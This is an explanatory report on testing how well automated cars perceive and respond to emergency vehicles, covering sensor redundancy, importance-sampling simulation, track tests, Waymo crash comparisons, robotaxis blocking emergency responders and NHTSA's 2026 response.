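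### Measurements on real sensors

Cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so their errors should be less correlated than those of two networks processing the same image, but it is still uncertain by how much. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, lists the dependence between errors of different sensor types among the problems not yet fully solved.

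The same group developed a way to estimate each sensor's reliability without ground truth, from how often overlapping sensors agree. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, tested it on an area covered by five real sensors, using a high-resolution lidar and human labellers to provide ground truth for comparison. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the approach to Waymo's public dataset. The estimates could come close to the true reliabilities but were sensitive to the choice of parameters.

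An estimate of that quality can expose a bad sensor, but it cannot support a claim that the correlation is below 0.01. The estimated number of objects that every sensor misses depends on the model's assumptions about how the sensors fail together, which is what the developer needs to establish.

### How smoke and glare defeat several sensors

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes independence as a reasonable assumption for some isolated conditions. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. Other conditions affect several sensors at once. Berk and colleagues name gusts of heavy rain and poorly reflecting objects as possible common causes of lidar and radar errors.

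Smoke from a fire scatters visible light and a lidar's near-infrared light in much the same way, so it can degrade the camera and lidar at the same time. Radar waves are thousands of times longer and mostly pass through. But radar gives a coarse picture, and its software often discards returns from stationary objects so that the car does not brake for bridges and signs. A fire truck parked in smoke may therefore be hard for all three sensors to detect.

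A shared condition can make sensors' misses correlated even if the sensors have no defect in common. Suppose two channels work perfectly in clear air, but each misses one truck in 10 in smoke, independently of the other. If one encounter in 100 involves smoke, each channel misses one truck in 1,000 overall. The two channels miss the same truck in one encounter in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is about 0.1.

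The remedy is to test the channels separately in each condition. For a joint rate of 1 in a million overall, the two channels in this example may both miss the same truck at most once in 10,000 encounters in smoke, so each may miss 1 in 100. Showing this takes about 370 encounters in smoke without a miss for each channel, plus the tests in clear air. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently in smoke, which may not be true if thick smoke hides the truck from both and thin smoke hides it from neither.

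Faults in the car can also defeat redundancy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns about software that freezes or delays a frame before the car combines its sensor data. At 60 mph, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes an object appear more than 5 metres from its true position. The paper also describes faults that combine an outside disturbance with wear or a misaligned sensor. Their symptoms can resemble ordinary clutter, so a fault detector designed for single faults may miss them.

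### The cost in false alarms

Two channels reduce missed objects only if either can make the car react on its own, but then a false alarm from either also makes it react. Berk, Schubert and colleagues describe the choice as a vote in which at least k of n sensors must confirm an object. The system accepts a false alarm if k sensors report it, and misses a real object if n − k + 1 sensors miss it.

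Suppose each sensor misses 1 real emergency vehicle in 1,000 and mistakes 1 ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for one, with all errors independent:

| Rule | Misses per million emergency vehicles | False alarms per million ordinary vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 2,000 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

The benefit of majority voting also depends on errors being independent. If errors have a correlation of 0.25, the model that Berk and colleagues use gives about 550 misses and 550 false alarms per million for the two-of-three rule.

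False alarms matter more for a rare class because there are so many ordinary vehicles to mistake for it. If a car passes 1,000 ordinary vehicles for every emergency vehicle, a single sensor in this example produces one false alarm for each real emergency vehicle. The either-of-two rule produces two.

Redundancy does not make testing for false alarms easier either. If an authority allows one phantom braking event per 100,000 miles, the complete system still needs to drive 300,000 miles without one. The two channels' false alarms add up, so each channel can produce only half as many as a single channel could. A developer can ease the conflict between preventing misses and preventing false alarms by having the car slow gently when one channel reports an object and brake hard only when both do. Slowing gently does little harm if the report is wrong, while braking hard could cause a rear-end collision.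 But waiting for the second channel before braking hard gives up the protection against misses when the car has the least time to stop.

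## Can simulation and staged tests replace road miles?

In a simulator or on a closed track, testers can create encounters with rare objects, such as ambulances, whenever they want instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. They then need to work out what the results imply for ordinary driving, where ambulances are rare, and whether the artificial encounters are close enough to real ones.

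### Testing hard cases more often than they occur

**Importance sampling** deals with the difference in frequency. Testers run difficult cases far more often than they occur on the road, and then give each failure a weight:

weight = frequency of the case in real driving / frequency of the case in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of runs

Active testing of labelled road data uses the same correction, but there the testers choose among recorded encounters instead of creating new ones.

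Suppose one emergency-vehicle encounter in 10,000 involves a fire truck in thick smoke, and the system fails in 20% of those. Smoke then causes a failure in one encounter in 50,000, and natural sampling takes 5 million runs to produce 100 such failures. If testers set half of the runs in smoke, they need only 1,000 runs. They weight each failure by smoke's real frequency divided by its test frequency, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000, which matches the true rate.

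This saving depends on knowing how often each condition occurs on the road, which a simulator cannot measure. If smoke occurs in one encounter in 1,000, the true rate is one in 5,000 and the estimate is ten times too low. Running a million more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The frequencies have to come from fleet logs, dispatch records or weather data. Simulation can therefore replace the miles a fleet drives to find failures, but not the miles needed to measure these frequencies.

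The test leaves out any condition that nobody imagined, so the estimate misses the failures that condition causes. Suppose the system also fails on every truck in a certain unusual livery, which nobody thought to test, and that one encounter in 5,000 involves such a truck. The livery would cause ten times as many failures as smoke, but the estimate would include none of them.

As with oversampled road data, spending runs on hard cases leaves few for ordinary ones. A single failure among the 500 runs without smoke would have a weight of about 2 and raise the overall estimate from one in 50,000 to about one in 500.

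### A statistical stand-in for the camera

Simulated driving tests often give the car perfect knowledge of its surroundings. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) warns that virtual tests can be too idealised, and calls perception error models an inexpensive remedy. A perception error model statistically imitates a detector. It takes facts about the scene, such as the distance to a vehicle and how much of it is hidden, and outputs the probability that the real detector would find the vehicle, so it needs no images.

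Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, combined such a model with importance sampling. In their example of why natural sampling fails, a detector finds an obstacle in 99% of images and a crash requires 20 misses in a row. A simulator that treats the misses as independent will then produce, on average, one crash in 10^40 runs.

One experiment ran YOLO, a widely used camera detector, on street photographs from the KITTI dataset. A small network then learned from 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict whether YOLO would detect an obstacle, given its type, position, orientation and how much of it was hidden. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, until the front car braked abruptly. Twenty times a second, the network determined whether the following car had detected the front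 car. If it had, and the front car was within 10 metres, the following car braked hard.

A program then adjusted the detection probabilities over ten rounds of 100 simulations, to make crashes frequent in the test without favoring ones that were needlessly improbable in reality. It left the detector almost unchanged at long range and weakened it only where a miss could cause a crash.

| How the simulator chose the misses | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
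|---|---|---|
| At their natural rate | 0 in 10,000 | 0 |
| At random, half the time | 77 in 100 | 2.6 × 10^−48 |
| At random, half the time | 748 in 1,000 | 4.8 × 10^−44 |
| By the learned rule | 52 in 100 | 5.0 × 10^−15 |

The rule of missing at random half the time produced the most crashes and the worst estimates. Nearly all of those crashes involved series of misses that are extremely unlikely under the error model, so they had tiny weights. With 100 runs, the estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below the learned rule's, yet its standard error was only 18% of its value. A small standard error therefore doesn't prove that an importance-sampling estimate is right. The learned rule's standard error was 76% of its estimate, and nobody can check that estimate by natural sampling, because it would take about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash.

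Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate a crash probability of 5 in a quadrillion, which is not believable for a camera detector that misses several percent of obstacles. The estimate is so low because their error model draws each detection independently, 20 times a second. Real misses come in runs, often for reasons the model leaves out. They acknowledge that it omits weather, time of day and reflections, and that it produces no false alarms. If the detector missed one vehicle in 100,000 in every frame, the crash probability would be about 1 in 100,000, or two billion times their estimate. Their work shows how to search for rare failures efficiently, but their estimate is not a guide to safety.

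Later models are more realistic. *EMPERROR* (2024) imitates false reports and misplaced boxes as well as misses, and its errors can depend on the whole scene, including groups of objects. It is meant to find plausible errors that lead planning software into danger, not to measure how often they happen. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) presents MIDAR, which imitates lidar detection. In a test that reconstructed vehicles' paths from detections, the position errors with MIDAR did not differ significantly from those with true lidar detection. Assuming perfect detection or dropping vehicles at random produced significantly different errors. This is good evidence against treating misses as random, although it does not show that MIDAR reproduces very rare misses.

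An error model for ambulances also has to be trained on real ambulances, including some the detector missed, and a good detector misses very few.

### Simulated traffic that drives dangerously

Other researchers have studied how surrounding traffic behaves. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trained simulated vehicles to cut in, brake or change lanes at the worst moments for the car under test.

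Importance sampling is difficult in such traffic because the weight of each run is a product of many ratios, one for every altered manoeuvre, so the weights can differ enormously in long runs with many vehicles. Liu and Feng had given this as the reason most earlier methods handled only short scenes with few vehicles. The *Nature* method alters only selected vehicles at selected moments. It trains them only on the moments that matter for safety, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

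Each test in the basic experiment was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 in the dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the dangerous traffic, but the reduction in tests was smaller because the crashes had unequal weights. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was 940-fold.

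The team also drove a real Lincoln car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The university itself said the method made testing "much cheaper" (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

That is true for crashes that start with another driver's manoeuvre. But Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather to future work. Their estimates are also "unbiased" only in that they agree on average with their own simulated traffic, so any difference between that traffic and real traffic remains in the result.

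### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Michigan group developed this method into the Driving Intelligence Test, a proposed independent examination for automated cars (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). They applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulator multiplied the probability of dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000, up to a cap, and weighted the crashes to correct for this.

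From about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashes once every 330 miles (0.00301 crashes per mile). That is about 1,000 times as often as human drivers, who crash once every 330,000 miles (0.000003 crashes per mile) by the team's figure from Michigan's crash records.

The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the records. This match is weaker evidence for the simulator than it seems, because the team had adjusted the drivers' lapses of attention to fit those records. The estimate also excludes laps on which the car got stuck, even though a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance.

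The test did not examine vision. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle and bypassed its perception module, even when they ran the software in a real car on the real track. A version of Autoware that mistook every fire truck for a van would therefore have had the same score. (The pass-or-fail Driver Licensing Test in the same study did let a Tesla use its own sensors on the track.) The conditions were also easy, with daylight, dry weather and a 30 mph speed limit.

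Leaving out perception helps separate the causes of crashes. Autoware crashed once every 330 miles with perfect information about the traffic, so better cameras would not have prevented those crashes. An authority would still need a separate test of whether the car recognises emergency vehicles. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensor data, which would bring vision into the test but also make the result depend on how realistic the images are.

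### Rendered images and real ones

A simulator used to test the vision network itself has to generate the data the sensors would record. It usually renders camera images as a video game does, from three-dimensional models of the street, the vehicles and the lighting. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways differences from reality can mislead testers. If the simulator is too easy, it hides failures that happen on the road and creates false confidence. If it produces failures that never happen on the road, engineers waste time on faults in the simulator.

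One comparison of a real camera recording with a similar simulation shows differences in the overall look of the image, the vehicle models, the road markings and the road users. None of these would confuse a human driver, but nobody knows in advance which of them will affect a network. Emergency lights are particularly hard to simulate. In the *PaniCar* experiments, flashing lights in the dark made detectors' confidence rise and fall. A simulator that draws the beacons as coloured patches, without the glare they cause in a real camera, would probably not reproduce that effect.

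Researchers measure the gap in several ways:

- They compare the internal values that a network computes from real and synthetic images.
- They run a detector on real and simulated sensor data with the same road and traffic, and compare what it finds.
- They drive a physical car and its simulated twin over the same course, and compare their behaviour.

When simulation is used to estimate an error rate, comparing the system's detections on simulated and real objects is more useful than comparing the images. A simulated fire truck can look convincing and still be easier for the system to recognise than a real one.

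Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% of them reported some measurement or validation. Only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as the accuracy of perception and the safety of the resulting driving. Even those 61 do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's outcome.

The NIST study of stop signs by Vassilev and colleagues is a typical compromise, combining 10,782 simulated scenarios with a small number of tests with a real vehicle. The vehicle's perception deteriorated as they had expected from the simulations. This agreement supports the general finding, but not any particular failure rate.

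### Scenarios or mileage

Developers who use simulation must also choose which situations to run. Scenario-based testing divides the operating domain into kinds of situation and tests each one, whereas mileage testing covers whatever situations arise on the road. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that neither method is always better at making a car safer.

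Their argument starts with a car that has a single fault, which engineers remove as soon as a test reveals it. Suppose the fault causes a failure in one situation in 10,000, and the budget allows 10,000 tests. The scenario plan divides the tests equally among 50 kinds of situation, so each kind gets 200.

| Where the fault occurs | Share of driving | Chance that mileage tests find it | Chance that scenario tests find it |
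|---|---|---|---|
| Only when an ambulance approaches from behind at night | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Only when following another car | 20% | 63% | 10% |

If scenario tests are split equally among n kinds of situation, they are better at finding a fault in one kind than the same number of tests drawn from ordinary driving when that kind makes up less than 1/n of driving. This favours scenario tests for emergency vehicles, if the list of scenarios includes them. A perception fault can also affect many kinds of situation, as when a low sun hides vehicles of every sort. Scenario tests are then better only if they trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

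The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent fewer failures than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

A licensing authority needs a failure rate as well as a list of repaired faults. Testers get the rate from scenario tests by weighting the results by each situation's share of real driving, as in stratified sampling. An unweighted 98% pass rate doesn't show how often the car would fail on the road, because the scenarios it failed may be common or very rare there.

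### Testing the simulator

Zhao and colleagues also propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, a measure of how far to trust a simulator. Testers estimate the failure rate from road tests and again from simulation. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence.

In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated tests, or 2.25%. The simulator fails because the calculation gives only 83% confidence that the difference is within the tolerance of 2 percentage points, and 95% is required. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 tests and just passes. The testers then run 50,000 simulations and find 1,415 near misses, or 2.83%. Allowing for the tolerance, they can say with 90% confidence that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

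The 500 road tests alone give a narrower range, 2.1% to 4.7%, at the same level of confidence, so the 50,000 simulations add nothing in this example. Zhao and colleagues say that a smaller tolerance would make the result more useful, but certifying it takes more road data. Suppose a system fails in one encounter in 1,000, and testers want to certify that the simulator's failure rate is within 50% of the real rate. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated runs, they would need about 15,000 real encounters. That is five times the 3,000 encounters without a failure that a direct test of a 1-in-1,000 limit requires.

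The expense is easier to justify if the developer can use the simulator for many later tests. But the measure compares failure rates for one version of the car, and a new network may react differently to the same rendered images. Matching rates can also hide different failures, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A simulator might be too hard in fog and too easy with flashing lights, and still give the right overall failure rate. They suggest a future version of the measure that gives more weight to hazards missing from the simulation than to false alarms, which would suit emergency vehicles better.

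### Track tests with real emergency vehicles

Testing with a real fire truck on a closed track avoids the problem of unrealistic images. The car senses the truck, its flashing beacons and its siren with its own cameras, lidar, radar and microphones. Testers can choose the distance, angle and light, and repeat an approach with the beacons off to see what difference the beacons make.

Track tests, however, usually involve very few trucks. Suppose a crew stages one approach every ten minutes for 50 hours, and the car recognises the truck in all 300 approaches. If those were independent encounters, the result would put the failure rate below 1%. But if they all involve the same truck, and the correlation between results is 0.9, they count as about one independent encounter. With five trucks and 60 approaches each, they count as five or six. Track tests are therefore good evidence of how darkness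 or distance affects the recognition of a particular truck, but weak evidence of how many other trucks the car would fail to recognise.

Safety also limits what testers can stage, since they cannot let a car drive at full speed towards an occupied fire truck to find out whether it brakes. The Michigan team used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. A dummy fire truck would need a realistic body and working beacons, or it would have the same weakness as a rendered one. Mcity's augmented-reality system can instead insert virtual vehicles into the camera images of a car driving on the track. The road and daylight are real, but an inserted ambulance is still rendered.

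Track tests can also check a simulator, using far fewer encounters than comparing failure rates would. Testers stage an approach on the track, reproduce it in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the network first recognises the truck. If it recognises the simulated truck at 120 metres but the real one only at 40, the simulator is too easy. A car that needs 50 metres to stop could then pass every simulated test and still hit the real truck.

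## What does the record of automated cars show about emergency vehicles?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers without using a simulator or a track. If the cars still met an active emergency vehicle once every 100 miles, they had about 2.7 million such encounters. Waymo publishes detailed data on its crashes, but it has not published a failure rate for these encounters.

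### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo drives, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

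The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

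| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo vehicles | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact. On that basis, chance cannot explain any of the three reductions. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the reduction after 38 times as much driving.

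Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

It is still unclear whether automated cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record without a death would barely be enough to show that the cars do no worse. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries. It also cites its own study, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced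 the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A study of crashes between human drivers would not reveal deaths that only a machine would cause.

### How far the comparison depends on its assumptions

Waymo's largest adjustment raises the human rate of injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably favours human drivers. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its figures also combine every software release since the driverless service began, so they would not show whether an old release had a higher crash rate than a new one.

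The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. This makes it the right comparison for judging how robotaxis affect today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that covers part of this difference. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

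The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that insurers fund, made an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Robotaxi companies had been reporting even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers considered only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough to report, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

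For driverless Waymo cars, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the rate would still be 37% below the human one. They relied on Waymo for the mileage. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

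Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars. Cars that often brake for false alarms should be hit from behind more often, so Waymos probably don't avoid crashes mainly by braking at everything, though they may still sometimes brake for objects that aren't there.

The same comparison cannot be made for Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. The data contained 50 reportable crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles. Waymo's results apply only to the places where it operates. According to Quartz (2026), its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo says that none of its current cities gets much snow.

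Tesla's own published comparisons show how much the choice of benchmark matters. In a letter to NHTSA released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. Tesla had counted only crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are more common. It had also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older. Both choices favour Tesla. Waymo's method avoids the first by comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes.

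### Why a good average can hide a bad class

Waymo's cars could be far worse than people at avoiding emergency vehicles without changing the published average much, because such crashes are a small share of all crashes. Suppose that 2 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers would have involved an emergency vehicle, and that Waymo's cars had ten times as many, or 20. Adding those 20 to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would lower its overall reduction from 82% to 80%, which is still inside the statistical interval.

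There is a way to examine one class without knowing how many miles the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in automated and human driving, and its reasoning leads to a simple formula:

relative crash rate for a class = overall relative crash rate × (class's share of automated crashes / class's share of human crashes)

Waymo's overall injury-crash rate is 0.18 times the human rate. If emergency vehicles were involved in 0.2% of human injury crashes and 1% of Waymo's, Waymo's rate for crashes involving them would be 0.9 times the human rate, so its advantage would almost disappear. Calculating the actual figure requires crash records that identify emergency vehicles, and none of the 11 crash types in Waymo's published comparison does. The result would also be imprecise for now, since 1% of Waymo's 183 injury crashes is fewer than two.

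Most of the harm may not appear in crash records, because a robotaxi can block an ambulance for two minutes without crashing. Even if a fire engine swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison unless its own vehicle was hit. Waymo has a sound reason for this, because police records do not count a human driver's car in that position either. But it means the crash rate cannot be used to measure whether the cars get out of the way.

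### Driver assistance and stationary vehicles

Tesla's cases are different because the cars had drivers. NHTSA investigated a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla then issued a recall in 2023, a software update that strengthened the warnings to inattentive drivers. Such a crash happens when the car does not stop and the driver does not notice in time. The update dealt mainly with the driver, so the recall alone provides little evidence of how often the cameras failed to detect a fire truck.

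Cars using driver assistance have also hit ordinary vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which Fords on hands-free driver assistance hit stationary vehicles. NTSB (2026) listed drunk driving, weak driver monitoring and flaws in Ford's system among its concerns. The board asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on while the system is in use, and to build monitoring that can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

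Driver assistance can fail to handle a stationary vehicle even when it has no flashing lights. To find out whether emergency vehicles are harder to detect, investigators would need to compare the crash rate per parked emergency vehicle with the rate per other stopped vehicle in similar places and light. In the *PaniCar* experiments, flashing lights lowered several detectors' confidence, which is a reason to expect a difference at night, but the number of Autopilot crashes cannot show how large that difference is on the road.

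Failing to yield is a separate problem. According to the senators' letter, former Tesla employees who labelled video from Full Self-Driving cars described cars that did not pull over for emergency vehicles. These reports are worth investigating, but labellers often see clips selected because something went wrong, so their accounts don't show how common the failure is.

### Robotaxis that block the way

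With no driver to blame, a robotaxi's failure lies somewhere in the company's own system. Four questions would usually locate it:

- Did the list of objects include the emergency vehicle, and how early?
- Did it have the right class, with its lights marked as flashing?
- Did the planner compute a manoeuvre that would have cleared the way?
- If the car asked a remote employee for help, how long did the answer take?

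The company's logs can answer all four, but a bystander's video shows only the resulting movement of the car.

The best-known case is from Austin in March 2026. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* reports that a Waymo froze in front of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting at a bar and stayed there until a police officer drove the Waymo out of the way. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* reports that Austin officials described a delay of about two minutes, apparently in the same incident.

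The car is more likely to have stopped at a confusing scene and then found no manoeuvre it rated as safe than to have missed the ambulance. If it had missed the ambulance, it would probably have kept driving, unless something else had stopped it. If the problem was in planning, a better camera would not have helped. But a misclassification could have had the same result, because a car that classified the ambulance as a van would have had no reason to reverse or mount a kerb to let it through. It is not possible to tell from the public accounts which happened.

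Other reports describe similar behaviour. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents through March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo. In June, an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building. Shepardson, of Reuters, cites local reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks to a burning apartment building.

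Some failures have little to do with recognising vehicles. The head of San Francisco's fire department complained that Waymos frequently block the exits of fire stations. A car can do this before any truck appears, but a map could be used to keep cars from stopping there. When a power cut in December stranded Waymos across San Francisco, staff had to retrieve more than 60 of them by hand. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a WIRED article reposted by Askhoma, reports that one emergency operator waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline. That delay was a staffing failure, which no test of the perception system would have predicted.

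Failures to obey hand signals are harder to diagnose. In 2024, Waymo said its cars could respond in real time to hand signals from police and fire crews. An Austin police leader has since said that the cars often ignore the signals. Either the software does not recognise the gesture, or it does but does not treat the person making it as someone to obey. The first problem calls for more training data, and the second for a change to the planner's rules. A test of whether the software can identify a police car would not reveal either error.

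### The Zoox recall

The Zoox case is the clearest because the company had to describe it in a recall report. On 20 June 2026, one of its robotaxis came upon heavy smoke from a fire, in a lane that nobody had yet closed with cones. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* recounts from the report that the car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the fire crew put out cones. The recall was a software update for 105 cars.

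The order of events suggests that the car reacted late to the smoke. It eventually responded, so it had not missed the scene completely, but it would not have needed to brake hard inside the smoke if it had recognised the danger at a distance. The perception software may have registered the smoke too late, or the planner may have had the information but no rule against driving into smoke. Zoox says the update improves its "existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", which covers both perception and planning.

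The incident also shows how people make a scene easier for automated cars to interpret. Once cones blocked the lanes, the car faced an object that perception systems are trained to detect. Before that, it had to interpret the smoke, as a human driver would have. A test that always includes the cones would therefore miss the hardest minutes of an emergency.

Engadget reports that, according to Zoox, this was the only time one of its cars had such trouble with smoke. That is weak reassurance without the number of smoky scenes the cars have encountered. If they had mishandled one scene out of 10, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 39%, compared with about 0.5% for one out of 1,000.

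### The regulator's letter and what followed

In a letter to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, reported "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this "a functional insufficiency" and denied that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

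"Functional insufficiency" is also a term in ISO 21448. If a car blocks an ambulance because of a functional insufficiency, the developer has to look for the same weakness in every car that runs the software, rather than treat the incident as a random fault in one car.

Morrison's claim about rarity is right for emergency vehicles as a whole, since a robotaxi meets one every few hours. Particular scenes are much rarer, and a smoke-filled lane without cones may be new to a small fleet like Zoox's. Waymo doesn't have that excuse, because its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, something that happens once in a million miles happens to them about four times a week.

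The letter is weaker evidence of how often the cars fail, because it contains no incident counts and names no company. It also combines failures of recognition with failures to respond, which need different repairs. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that the letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. NHTSA did say it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions and would use its enforcement powers against those who fail to act.

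Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. It had answered the earlier complaints by saying that it had trained more than 35,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars and had changed some internal policies after the San Francisco power cut. Training may help an officer move a stopped robotaxi faster, but an ambulance stuck behind it has already lost time. Of the responses made public, only Zoox's recall changes how a car perceives or reacts to a scene.

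According to Fischer, NHTSA announced on 30 July that it was opening a public docket on new guidance, which will cover how automated cars interact with emergency workers, and starting a three-year project to develop a national performance standard. On the same day, less than six weeks after the smoke incident, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

A bill in Congress from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further. It would require a hotline that responds within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes that one San Francisco operator waited. Emergency services could order robotaxis to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have to set minimum performance standards within two years. An order to avoid an area doesn't depend on the car's vision, so it is a good safeguard against a network's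 mistakes at a known fire, but it doesn't help in the first few minutes of an emergency or with an ambulance still on its way.

### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

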